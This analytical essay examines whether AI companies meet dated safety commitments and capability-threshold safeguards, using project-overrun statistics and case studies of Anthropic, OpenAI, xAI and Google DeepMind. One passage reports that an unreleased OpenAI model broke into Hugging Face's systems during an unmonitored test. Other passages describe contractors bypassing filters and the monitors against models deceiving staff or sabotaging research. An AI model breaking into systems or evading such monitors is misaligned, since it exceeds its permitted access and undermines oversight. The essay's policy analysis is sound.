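The Standish Group, a consultancy, has published some of the most widely quoted statistics on software failure. According to its CHAOS Report, as cited by Little, only 20% of projects finish on time relative to their original plan. Budzier and Flyvbjerg write that other researchers have questioned the rigour of such studies and their opaque data collection, and that surveys of companies' projects found no sign of the crisis Standish described. They also cite work by Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef showing that Standish's definitions of success and failure can harm an organisation that adopts them. For example, if success means keeping to the original estimate, a manager can succeed by padding it. Given these criticisms, it is safer to leave the 20% figure out of a forecast.

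The Oxford data are better documented, but they also have gaps. For the 2022 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for their records, and 29 agreed. They suspect that firms that keep good records and are willing to share them also run their projects better than most. If so, overruns are probably worse than the data show.

In the 2022 paper, costs more than doubled in 26.5% of the IT projects that went over budget. Readers can mistake this for a share of all IT projects, as *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explained. Of all 4,677 projects with cost data, 495, or about 11%, more than doubled in cost.

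A harder problem is deciding which estimate to measure an overrun from. In 1996 a British government agency and the company that ran post office counters hired a contractor to change how 17 million people collected their benefits. Budzier and Flyvbjerg recount that by the end of that year, the project had a new plan that allowed twelve months to develop the system instead of seven. If development had then taken exactly twelve months, it would have been 71% late by the first plan but on time by the second. The partners gave up in May 1999 with the software unfinished.

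Researchers have argued over this question in construction. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed Flyvbjerg's figures for transport projects. They objected to measuring overruns from early budgets, which officials set before anyone has decided exactly what to build, because a later decision to add a station then looks like a bad estimate. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the construction contract. They also argued that one can't conclude from the figures that anybody lied.

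Flyvbjerg and several co-authors replied that overruns should be measured from the estimate decision-makers had when they chose to build, because that estimate misled them. They also accused their critics of statistical errors.

Both sides' measurements can be right, since a contractor and a finance minister need to know different things. For AI safety, Flyvbjerg's starting point seems more useful, because a company commits to a capability threshold and keeps training models based on an early estimate of how long the protections will take. But the 2022 dataset measures overruns from the final business case, when much of the planning is over, so a safety team that has only a rough sketch of a filter should expect a larger overrun than those projects had.

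When Little looked at real projects, the range of error in estimates stayed nearly as wide late in the work as it had been at the start. Many managers believe that estimates become reliable once work is under way, an idea they call the cone of uncertainty. According to *The Cone of Uncertainty*, the cone's original ranges came from the judgement of one engineer, Barry Boehm, and not from data. Boehm described them as subjective in a footnote to his 1981 book.

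Airbus had a similar experience with its A380 airliner. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recount that the company announced a six-month delay in 2005 and another in 2006, and that by 2010 it still hadn't caught up with its production plans. When a safety team that is already late gives a new date, a planner should correct it the same way as the original date.

All of the IT figures also predate the use of AI to write software. AI should shorten projects by speeding up coding, but managers who expect this will also set shorter schedules, so the overrun ratio may not improve.

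### Which records fit which mitigation

AI mitigations have little in common as engineering, so they need different reference classes.

| Mitigation | Closest past projects | Where to start a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters and monitoring | Software projects at private companies | About 1.2 times the plan, with 1.7 to 2 times as a bad case |
| Security against criminals and insiders | Company-wide IT and security upgrades | About a year for the most urgent steps, before any overrun |
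| Security against states | Large construction and hardware programmes | Five years or so, before any overrun |
| Alignment methods | Open research | A probability of success, as well as a date |

Misuse filters are the easiest safeguard to compare with past software projects. If a team plans to build one in 20 weeks, it would take 25 weeks with the typical delay from the 1,355 public projects, 34 with the delay of the extreme sixth, and 40 with Landmark's average. The overrun could be smaller, because a filter is a smaller project than a $130 million government system and a private company builds it. However, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that projects were three times as likely to become extreme cases when the people working on them described them as unique, and people at an AI company will often describe a new safeguard that way.

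IT records have another weakness as a guide to filters. A payroll system is finished when it goes live and pays people correctly, but a team may have to repair and retest a live filter several times before it withstands hired attackers. Ordinary software projects also find faults in testing, but attackers testing a filter can respond to each repair by looking for new ways in. The IT ratios are therefore better for forecasting when a filter will be running than when it will have been shown to work.

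### Security against states

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND (2024) drew on written sources and interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks it should mostly stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
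| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These included keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outside experts to stage realistic attacks. Protection against the most capable states (SL5) could take far longer, for example five years, and in 2024 RAND judged it not yet possible. Companies would need, among other things, completely isolated networks and new hardware that could run a model for users without exposing its weights.

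The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a major state that had made attacking it a priority. Planners therefore have to allow for the chance that a company completes the whole SL5 list on time and still isn't secure.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out detailed requirements, in March 2026. They hope AI companies will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if the companies immediately start the slow parts: constructing shielded buildings, vetting staff at several levels of trust, and persuading chip makers to add security features that take years to develop.

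This looks much more like building a power plant than writing a filter. It's hard to say how close the comparison is, since a secure data centre is simpler than a reactor and companies build data centres often. RAND's five years would become a little over six with the 24% overrun typical of big public IT projects, and more than nine with Vogtle's ratio. But RAND's figure was only an example and may already include some slack.

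Companies may still be far from the higher security levels. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. RAND generally advises completing one level before investing in the next, but says companies that need to climb several levels within a few years should immediately start the higher-level measures that take a long time.

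Thiergart and colleagues describe an AI company close to fully automating its own research as a primary case for SL5. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy may not call for SL5 at that point, but a company that wanted SL5 in place by then would have been more than a year late, even if SL5 were ready in 2028 as targeted.

Securing the weights may not be enough either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five further levels of protection for the research methods behind the models. A company can keep its weights in one secure place, but its methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Plans that cover only the weights leave out the time needed to protect these methods.

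### Research that may never finish

Project records are least useful for alignment methods, which aim to make a model reliably pursue what its developers intend. Nobody has a list of planned and actual dates for a few hundred similar efforts. Most completed software projects were also started by people who knew roughly how to build them. An alignment team, however, may spend three years trying to show that a model isn't hiding its intentions and then find that its approach doesn't work on more capable models.

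Parts of the security programme have this problem too. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks on the models that learn from it, but they call reliable detection an open research problem and say it is uncertain whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. We therefore can't forecast when reliable detection will be ready by adding 24% to a planned schedule.

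Research can fail outright, so a company can't make up for a late mitigation by switching to a research project with an earlier target date. If a filter is 80% likely to be ready within a year, and an alignment method that would make it unnecessary has a 50% chance of ever working, the filter is more likely to be ready within the year, even if the researchers hope to finish in six months.

### Programmes that finished on time

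Some difficult projects finish close to schedule. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a bank in the United Arab Emirates that was replacing its core systems when it agreed to merge with another bank. The merger doubled the size of the project and left 18 months to finish it, but the schedule slipped by only 7%. The managers refused to change the scope, kept their staff, built the system in separate modules, and judged all work by whether it brought them closer to going live. *A reflection on why large public IT projects fail* (Holgeid and Thompson, 2013) also recommends splitting large projects into manageable pieces. An AI company could use most of these methods, but it can't keep the scope of a filter fixed when attackers find a new method.

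The Year 2000 repairs were a much larger success. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. The US Social Security Administration started work on the problem in 1989. The federal government told its agencies to have their most important systems ready by 31 March 1999, nine months early. About 92% of those systems were ready by that date, and 99.9% were ready by mid-December. If the deadline had been 31 December and the same share had missed it, about one in twelve of those systems would have entered 2000 without its repairs.

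The Y2K engineers had some advantages that safety teams lack. They knew the deadline years ahead, and their colleagues couldn't make it arrive sooner. The fault was simple, though it appeared in millions of places, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. They could also fix the most important systems first. A safety team can prioritize to some extent, but it doesn't know its deadline and has no equivalent of the clock test.

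A project with a hard deadline can also launch on time but not work. The US government opened its health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, on schedule in October 2013, but only six people managed to enrol on the first day. A release date for an AI model could put the same pressure on the team responsible for its safeguards.

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, is the success that most resembles open research. It began in May 2020 and aimed to have the first doses ready by January 2021. The government backed six vaccines. American regulators authorised two of them in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorised the other two. The programme also had a target of 300 million doses by January 2021, but had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

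Only two of the six vaccines met the deadline, so a government that had picked one at random would have had a one in three chance of success. Six independent attempts, each with that chance, would have a 91% chance of producing at least one success. The government also helped by paying companies to manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on the new type of vaccine that finished first helped too.

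AI companies could likewise pursue several methods at once when any one of them would be enough. This would help less if the methods shared a weakness, as alignment techniques might if they all depended on reading a model's written reasoning. The vaccine makers also had a test that everyone accepted. Regulators announced in June 2020 that they expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases, and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could measure that. Alignment researchers have no agreed trial like this, so if one of six methods worked, they might not be able to tell which.

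## How AI companies have kept dated safety promises

The best guide to whether AI companies will meet their safety deadlines would be how they handled earlier ones, but there aren't many, and most if-then commitments have no date. The fullest record comes from Anthropic, which published the first dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 February 2026 and has logged its changes to them since. For other companies, the evidence is an international pledge from 2024 and a few announcements.

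### Anthropic's closed goals

Anthropic (2026) describes the Roadmap as a "forcing function" that gets different departments to work on the same safety projects. The company can change the Roadmap's goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't carry them out. By 19 October 2026 it had closed seven goals, and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves their original wording.

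| Goal | Date set | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 19 Feb | 1 April | High | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 Feb | 1 April | High | Logged as complete 2 April |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risks | 19 Feb | 1 July | None given | Logged as complete 8 July |
| Checks that training follows Claude's Constitution | 19 Feb | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired 19 October, partly unmet |
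| Automated jailbreak-finding method | 19 Feb | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished 6 October |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase | 2 April | 15 May, later 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved" 30 September |
| Prototype that ties outputs to a model's weights | 2 April | 30 September | None given | Finished 30 September |

The first three goals were to write or choose something. The data-retention report covered customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't store, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report three days early and promised to set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it said it wouldn't, because a major project to improve retention for certain future models was already under way and didn't need a public deadline. Anthropic met both deadlines, but the project that would change its safeguards has no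 deadline.

The jailbreak-finding method is the most impressive success. Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had tried to break its biological weapons filters for bounties between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had called this a research problem whose progress "may be hard to predict", but finished the work in 229 days instead of the planned 316, an overrun ratio of 0.72.

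Anthropic also delivered on schedule its prototype for linking a model's outputs to its weights, which is meant to reveal whether someone has secretly altered or replaced the model. The company used to call the technique "provable inference" but now calls it "inference verification" because it thinks it can get high assurance in several ways. This aim is slightly looser than proof, but the prototype runs on Anthropic's real systems and performs the check the company described in April.

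### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic planned to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of training data against it, and assess whether the models follow it. The assessments were to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by trying its assessments on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

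Anthropic had high confidence in the parts that didn't need interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did, but roughly the opposite happened. Interpretability became an important part of the assessments and appeared in all the recent reports on new models. The tests with misaligned models, which didn't depend on interpretability, were less extensive than Anthropic had intended.

Anthropic also stopped routinely checking its training data. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and Anthropic later repeated it on a sample with the same result. The check may have been redundant, in which case dropping it was sensible, or it may have been too weak to find problems. Outsiders don't have enough detail to tell which.

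The company retired the goal 18 days after its target date and said it needed more time to think about which alignment goals are most effective. It promised to keep updating the public Constitution, but the Roadmap no longer has an alignment goal with a calendar date.

### Goals still open

On 19 October, five goals were open.

| Goal | Target |
|---|---|
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
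| Automated investigation of attacks that misuse Claude | 1 January 2027 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy framework for the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 |
| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic can easily meet the January policy goal, because publishing an explanation of why it has no proposal would be enough. The two goals due on 1 January are much more demanding. They were also among the goals Anthropic expected to have mostly finished by the time it reached its automated R&D threshold, which it announced in November.

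### A 43-day plan that took 181 days

The clearest slip was on the mock secure research environment, a small-scale trial of how Anthropic's researchers would work under extreme security. On 2 April, the company promised to finish the first phase by 15 May. That phase only involved listing the components needed and making a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines.

planned duration = 2 April to 15 May = 43 days

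actual duration = 2 April to 30 September = 181 days

overrun ratio = 181 / 43 = 4.2

Anthropic moved the date on 5 May, ten days before the phase was due. It said it had decided to put the people and resources into its broader list of security improvements, where it expected them to do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

This differs from the usual planning fallacy, because nobody has said that the inventory took more work than expected. The company may even have been right to delay the mitigation, but a good reason for the delay doesn't make a model reach a capability threshold any later. A forecast based on past projects would have allowed for this kind of delay, because other organisations also reassign staff.

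The ratio depends heavily on which plan is the starting point. Measured from the revised plan of 5 May, the project took exactly as long as planned, 148 days. In its original February goal, Anthropic also said that each security project should lead to a working answer to its main questions within six months. That put the deadline at about 2 October, and the project finished just in time. The 15 May date may therefore have been an optimistic first milestone in a project that was otherwise on course. Still, someone who relied on that date in April would have waited more than four times as long as they expected.

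Anthropic's Roadmap of 5 May gave the new date as 30 September in its list of changes but as 15 September in its main text. The company corrected the mistake on 29 July.

### Reduced scope as hidden lateness

A completion date can hide a delay if the team finishes less than it promised. Suppose a team plans to build a filter with five equal parts in 100 days, and has finished four of them on day 100. At the same pace, it will finish the fifth on day 125, an overrun ratio of 1.25. If it instead drops the fifth part and announces on day 100 that the filter is done, its recorded ratio is 1.0.

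A partly completed safety project may still lack the protection needed to stop an attacker. Anthropic's April description of the mock secure environment included isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security controls. By the end of September, the company had built prototype environments and measured how much they would slow its researchers down, which was more than the first phase required. It had also begun to put some of the listed controls into production. But it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

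On the day it announced this, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its broader security goal, which is due on 1 July 2027. The two pieces of work aren't identical, but if the second replaces the first, the physical part of the plan will arrive nine months after the rest.

A company can also narrow a goal by rewording it. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the updated version, and called the change a clarification. If the company revised the Constitution in January and deployed a model trained on it in May, the first wording would require it to publish the new text by April, and the second by August.

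Some edits make a goal harder. The company added the data-centre work and a second new area of security to a goal without changing its date. To keep a fair record, an outsider should save the goal's wording and test of success on the day the company sets the date. If the company later drops part of the goal, the outsider should keep that part on the list as unfinished and add its new date once the company sets one.

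### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, so they had 265 days.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that each company had promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each had also promised that, in extreme cases, it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

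The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked just after the deadline and found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

Six of the original sixteen companies still had no published framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks that month, ten of them from the original sixteen. The other two were Nvidia and the coding company Magic, which MLex (2025) reported had signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, together with the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. MiniMax and 01.ai had no published framework in December either.

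This promise was easy to keep by the standards of the field, because it required a policy document rather than a working mitigation, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published examples that others could copy. Six of the sixteen companies still failed to keep it, which suggests that the difficulty of the work wasn't the main obstacle. Companies that missed the deadline faced little beyond bad publicity.

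The frameworks that companies published were often too vague to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the level of risk it would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. When a threshold is that vague, nobody can establish when a model reached it, so nobody can show that a mitigation was late.

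### xAI's three months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework dated 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered neither the models xAI already had nor the ones it was building. Many of its thresholds were placeholders. For a test of practical virology skills, for example, xAI (2025) wrote "X%" and suggested 15%, next to a note that the best models already scored 35.4%. It planned to release an updated version within three months.

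xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own three-month deadline of 10 May. It took 191 days instead of 89, an overrun ratio of 2.1. A second copy of the draft is dated 20 February, and counting from that date gives a ratio of 2.0. If a draft full of placeholders didn't meet the Seoul deadline, xAI was more than six months late.

xAI also finished less than it had outlined. The August version kept most of the tests of dangerous knowledge, but dropped the column of thresholds for them. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published soon afterwards, called the loss of thresholds the biggest difference between the two versions. That goes slightly too far, because the new version did set two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the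 time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The company said it planned to add more.

xAI had spent an extra three months on the document, but the second limit still lasted about a week. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

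### Two older promises

OpenAI made the most ambitious dated promise in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment programme. It aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people by July 2027, but said it might not reach this goal. OpenAI pledged the programme 20% of the computing power it had secured by the announcement.

Both leaders of OpenAI's four-year alignment programme, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, about ten months after it began. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then ended the programme, disbanding the team and moving its work to other groups. The company still does alignment research, and someone may still solve the problems the programme was meant to solve by its July 2027 deadline.

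OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team more than three years before the team's 2027 deadline, so anyone checking only whether companies meet their deadlines would have found nothing wrong until then. For long research projects, staff and computing power are better early signs of whether a promise will be kept.

Google DeepMind's promise is harder to classify. When it published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it aimed to have the framework fully implemented by early 2025. In February 2025 it published a second version and said it had built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. This met the target if "implemented" meant only testing models for dangerous abilities, but the announcement doesn't show whether the mitigations were ready too. Google DeepMind had not published criteria that would settle which meaning applied.

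### Counting the outcomes

The table below leaves out the Google DeepMind promise and the four companies that signed the Seoul commitments days before the deadline. A goal counts as met if Anthropic logged it as complete within a week of the target date, because Anthropic may log work a few days after finishing it.

| Promise | Met | Met with reduced scope | Late | Dropped or never delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
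| Anthropic's seven closed goals | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul frameworks, sixteen original signatories | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| xAI's updated framework | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Several of these choices are debatable. The four Seoul frameworks in the second column belong to companies that hadn't fulfilled every part of the pledge in February but had a framework by December 2025. Some of the four may only have published late. The retired alignment goal is in the same column because Anthropic did most of the work, though the goal could also be called dropped. The mock secure environment was late and smaller than planned, but appears only as late.

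The total of 11 out of 25 isn't a useful success rate because 16 of the 25 cases are the same promise to publish a document. Anthropic's own seven goals are a better guide, but the number met depends on who assesses them. Anthropic says it completed six and retired one. The table counts five as met. An assessor who treated every log date as the completion date and allowed no grace period would count three met, three late and one dropped.

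Seven cases are also too few to distinguish a reliable company from an unreliable one. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of keeping each date, it would keep at least five of them 23% of the time. If it had a 90% chance, it would keep five or fewer 15% of the time. These figures assume the goals are independent, but they aren't, because Anthropic delayed one to speed up another.

The six goals with a completion date have a median overrun ratio of about 1.0 and an average of about 1.5. IT projects show a similar gap between median and average, but here the gap comes entirely from the mock secure environment, without which the average would be 0.95. The average leaves out the one goal that Anthropic retired, because that goal has no ratio.

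Another weakness is that Anthropic grades itself. It chose the goals, decided whether it had met them, and redacted parts of the public Roadmap to protect its security and intellectual property. Still, it has been fairly candid. It published the delay, the missing physical controls and the shortfall in alignment testing, none of which an outsider could easily have discovered. A company that publishes no dates, or keeps no log, can look more reliable than Anthropic because nobody can check whether it kept its promises.

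A record of whether companies met their dates also leaves out promises that they weakened before the due date and promises that never had one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that, according to the Future of Life Institute, the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. When the Roadmap first appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was a plan and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic could change any of it. If he is right, meeting every date would show that Anthropic plans well, but not that it would stick to a promise that had become difficult to keep.

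The goals also differ too much in difficulty to support a single forecast. Anthropic was highly confident that it would finish the data-retention report and choose its security projects on time. Each was due in 41 days, and it finished both about on schedule. Neither task resembles building a new safeguard and showing that it withstands attack. The jailbreak-finding method, which Anthropic finished early, is more similar, but it tests filters and doesn't block anything itself.

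The timing of the count also makes Anthropic's record look better. In February, Anthropic set three goals for 1 January 2027. It finished one early, a method for finding jailbreaks, and that already counts as a success. The other two, automated investigations and central records, won't be counted until they are finished or the date passes. If both are late, Anthropic's score will fall from five out of seven to five out of nine.

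## What happened when models reached capability thresholds

An if-then commitment is harder to meet than a goal with a calendar date, because the company can't plan around a known deadline. It has to act when a model turns out to be dangerous, whether or not the safeguards team has finished. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had models that reached a capability threshold or came close to one.

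### Anthropic switches on ASL-3

Anthropic had about three months' warning that it might need ASL-3 protections. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote in the system card, the safety report published alongside a model, that its next model could well need them. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold, but it said it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It switched on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution on the day of the release.

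The package included filters for dangerous biology and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. A large model's weights fill an enormous file, so the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft.

Anthropic used the threshold correctly by acting before the evidence was conclusive. More testing might have settled the question, but in the meantime Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or release it with weaker protection.

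The security half of the package is more doubtful. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's definition of that term covered any employee with lasting or temporary access to systems that process the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He also doubted that the change was small, because outsiders didn't know how many employees could get that kind of access. Anthropic treated it as a minor change in scope. The company kept controls against insiders without such access, and said it would strengthen protection against those with it while preparing for the next safety level.

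Anthropic may be right that insiders with access to the weights are too hard to stop at this level, although RAND's scale puts insiders at the third of its five levels. The timing of the change is harder to defend, because an April forecast of when ASL-3 security would be ready would have been about a different standard from the one Anthropic met in May. Nobody outside the company can tell how late Anthropic would have been in meeting the original standard.

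### OpenAI's High level in biology

OpenAI also anticipated reaching its first threshold. In February 2025, it wrote in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June, it said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level. On 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.

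Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two-stage monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the answers were dangerous. OpenAI had already used a similar monitor on earlier models that it didn't rate High, so by July it had some experience running one.

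The five months between the warning and the release probably helped a good deal, because OpenAI could build and test its safeguards on weaker models, where mistakes were less dangerous. But the public record doesn't show when OpenAI's own staff first had a model with these abilities, so we can conclude only that the safeguards were ready for release.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Cybersecurity went less smoothly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 27% of a set of hacking exercises, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. That month, OpenAI said it expected a model to cross the High threshold soon, and in December it said it would plan as though each new model might do so. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the first to reach High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

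OpenAI had prepared for customers who might misuse the model. It offered fuller access to vetted security professionals and sent suspicious requests to a weaker model. However, its framework also called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, before large-scale use of a model rated High for cyber capability.

Within a week, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. It argued that the company had also broken California's SB 53 by departing from its own framework.

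OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model had both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy, the ability to keep working on a goal for a long time without help. OpenAI said the model lacked that autonomy, but it relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

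OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy. A model that can break into computers but soon loses track of its task is less likely to cause a disaster by itself. But the framework made the requirement depend on the cyber level, and OpenAI explained the extra condition in the safety report for the very model the rule would otherwise have covered. The company could have changed the framework's wording in December, when it was already planning for High models.

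The disputed safeguard mattered in practice. That summer, a different, unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that nobody was monitoring.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets a lower alert threshold for each, to warn staff that a model could reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

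Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google's alert for cyber attacks. In its June 2025 technical report, Google said the model had not reached the critical level but a successor might do so soon. Google planned to test more often and speed up work on mitigations. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added protections as a precaution while it investigated further. In November, Gemini 3 Pro also set off the cyber alert but was still below the critical level.

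An alert helps only if staff use the time it gives them and the next model doesn't jump straight past the critical level. Google's reports say that work on mitigations was speeding up, but they give no dates against which outsiders could check its progress. Google did not declare that any of these models had reached a critical level, so its framework's strictest requirement, a safety case before release, did not yet apply.

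### Holding back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not offer it to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations that could use it to repair important systems. The programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

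No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this hold. The company's risk reports focus on misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that they still don't treat cyber attacks as a core threat. So management's judgement, rather than an if-then commitment, produced the clearest example of a company holding back a model until it had safeguards.

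The hold ended with Claude Fable 5, which came from the same training as Mythos 5, a more restricted model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June. If Fable 5 reached the public that day, the hold lasted 63 days. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the April announcement, so the company relied on its own restraint for longer than that.

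The hold also had a security gap. In April, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it included Mythos Preview, which was running without blocking filters for biology.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody took model weights or customer data. But for about two weeks, people Anthropic had not chosen could also reach the withheld model.

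### A blunt filter first

Even after the wait, Anthropic didn't have the biology filter it wanted. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The filter also blocked questions from doctors, students and people asking about their lab results.

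A broad filter is quicker to build because it doesn't have to distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology, which can be very similar. To develop captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could come from a drug company or a poisoner.

After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should block, asked experts to comment, and retrained the filter on new data made from the rules. On 7 August it announced that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. It had checked that the filter still generally caught harmful content and professional research with dangerous uses. The filter continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design.

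Anthropic says that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the general release by "weeks or months". If the launch was on 9 June, the improved filter came 59 days later, which fits that estimate.

A team can keep a mitigation from being late by building a crude, safe version first and making it more precise after the model is released. A delay in the harder work then inconveniences users but doesn't expose anyone to a weapon. This works only for dangers that a company can block by subject. A company can block nearly all biology and still have a product, but a coding assistant that refused nearly all code would be worthless. Once the model is on sale, customers push to loosen the filter, so each new version of the filter needs to be tested as carefully as the first.

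### Eleven months without filters

The most serious known gap in these safeguards went unnoticed for almost a year. Anthropic turned on its biology filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not apply them to any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data.

The Next Web, drawing on the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August, reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating fixed answers.

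The cause was a single software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off all blocking, as well as the logging that would have passed suspicious conversations to reviewers. Without those logs to show that blocking was off, staff later had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

Anthropic's policy allows it to exempt trusted users from the filters, so an exemption for contractors might have been legitimate with proper vetting. But outside firms did the vetting, and Anthropic says many of them couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models. It says such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms before April 2026.

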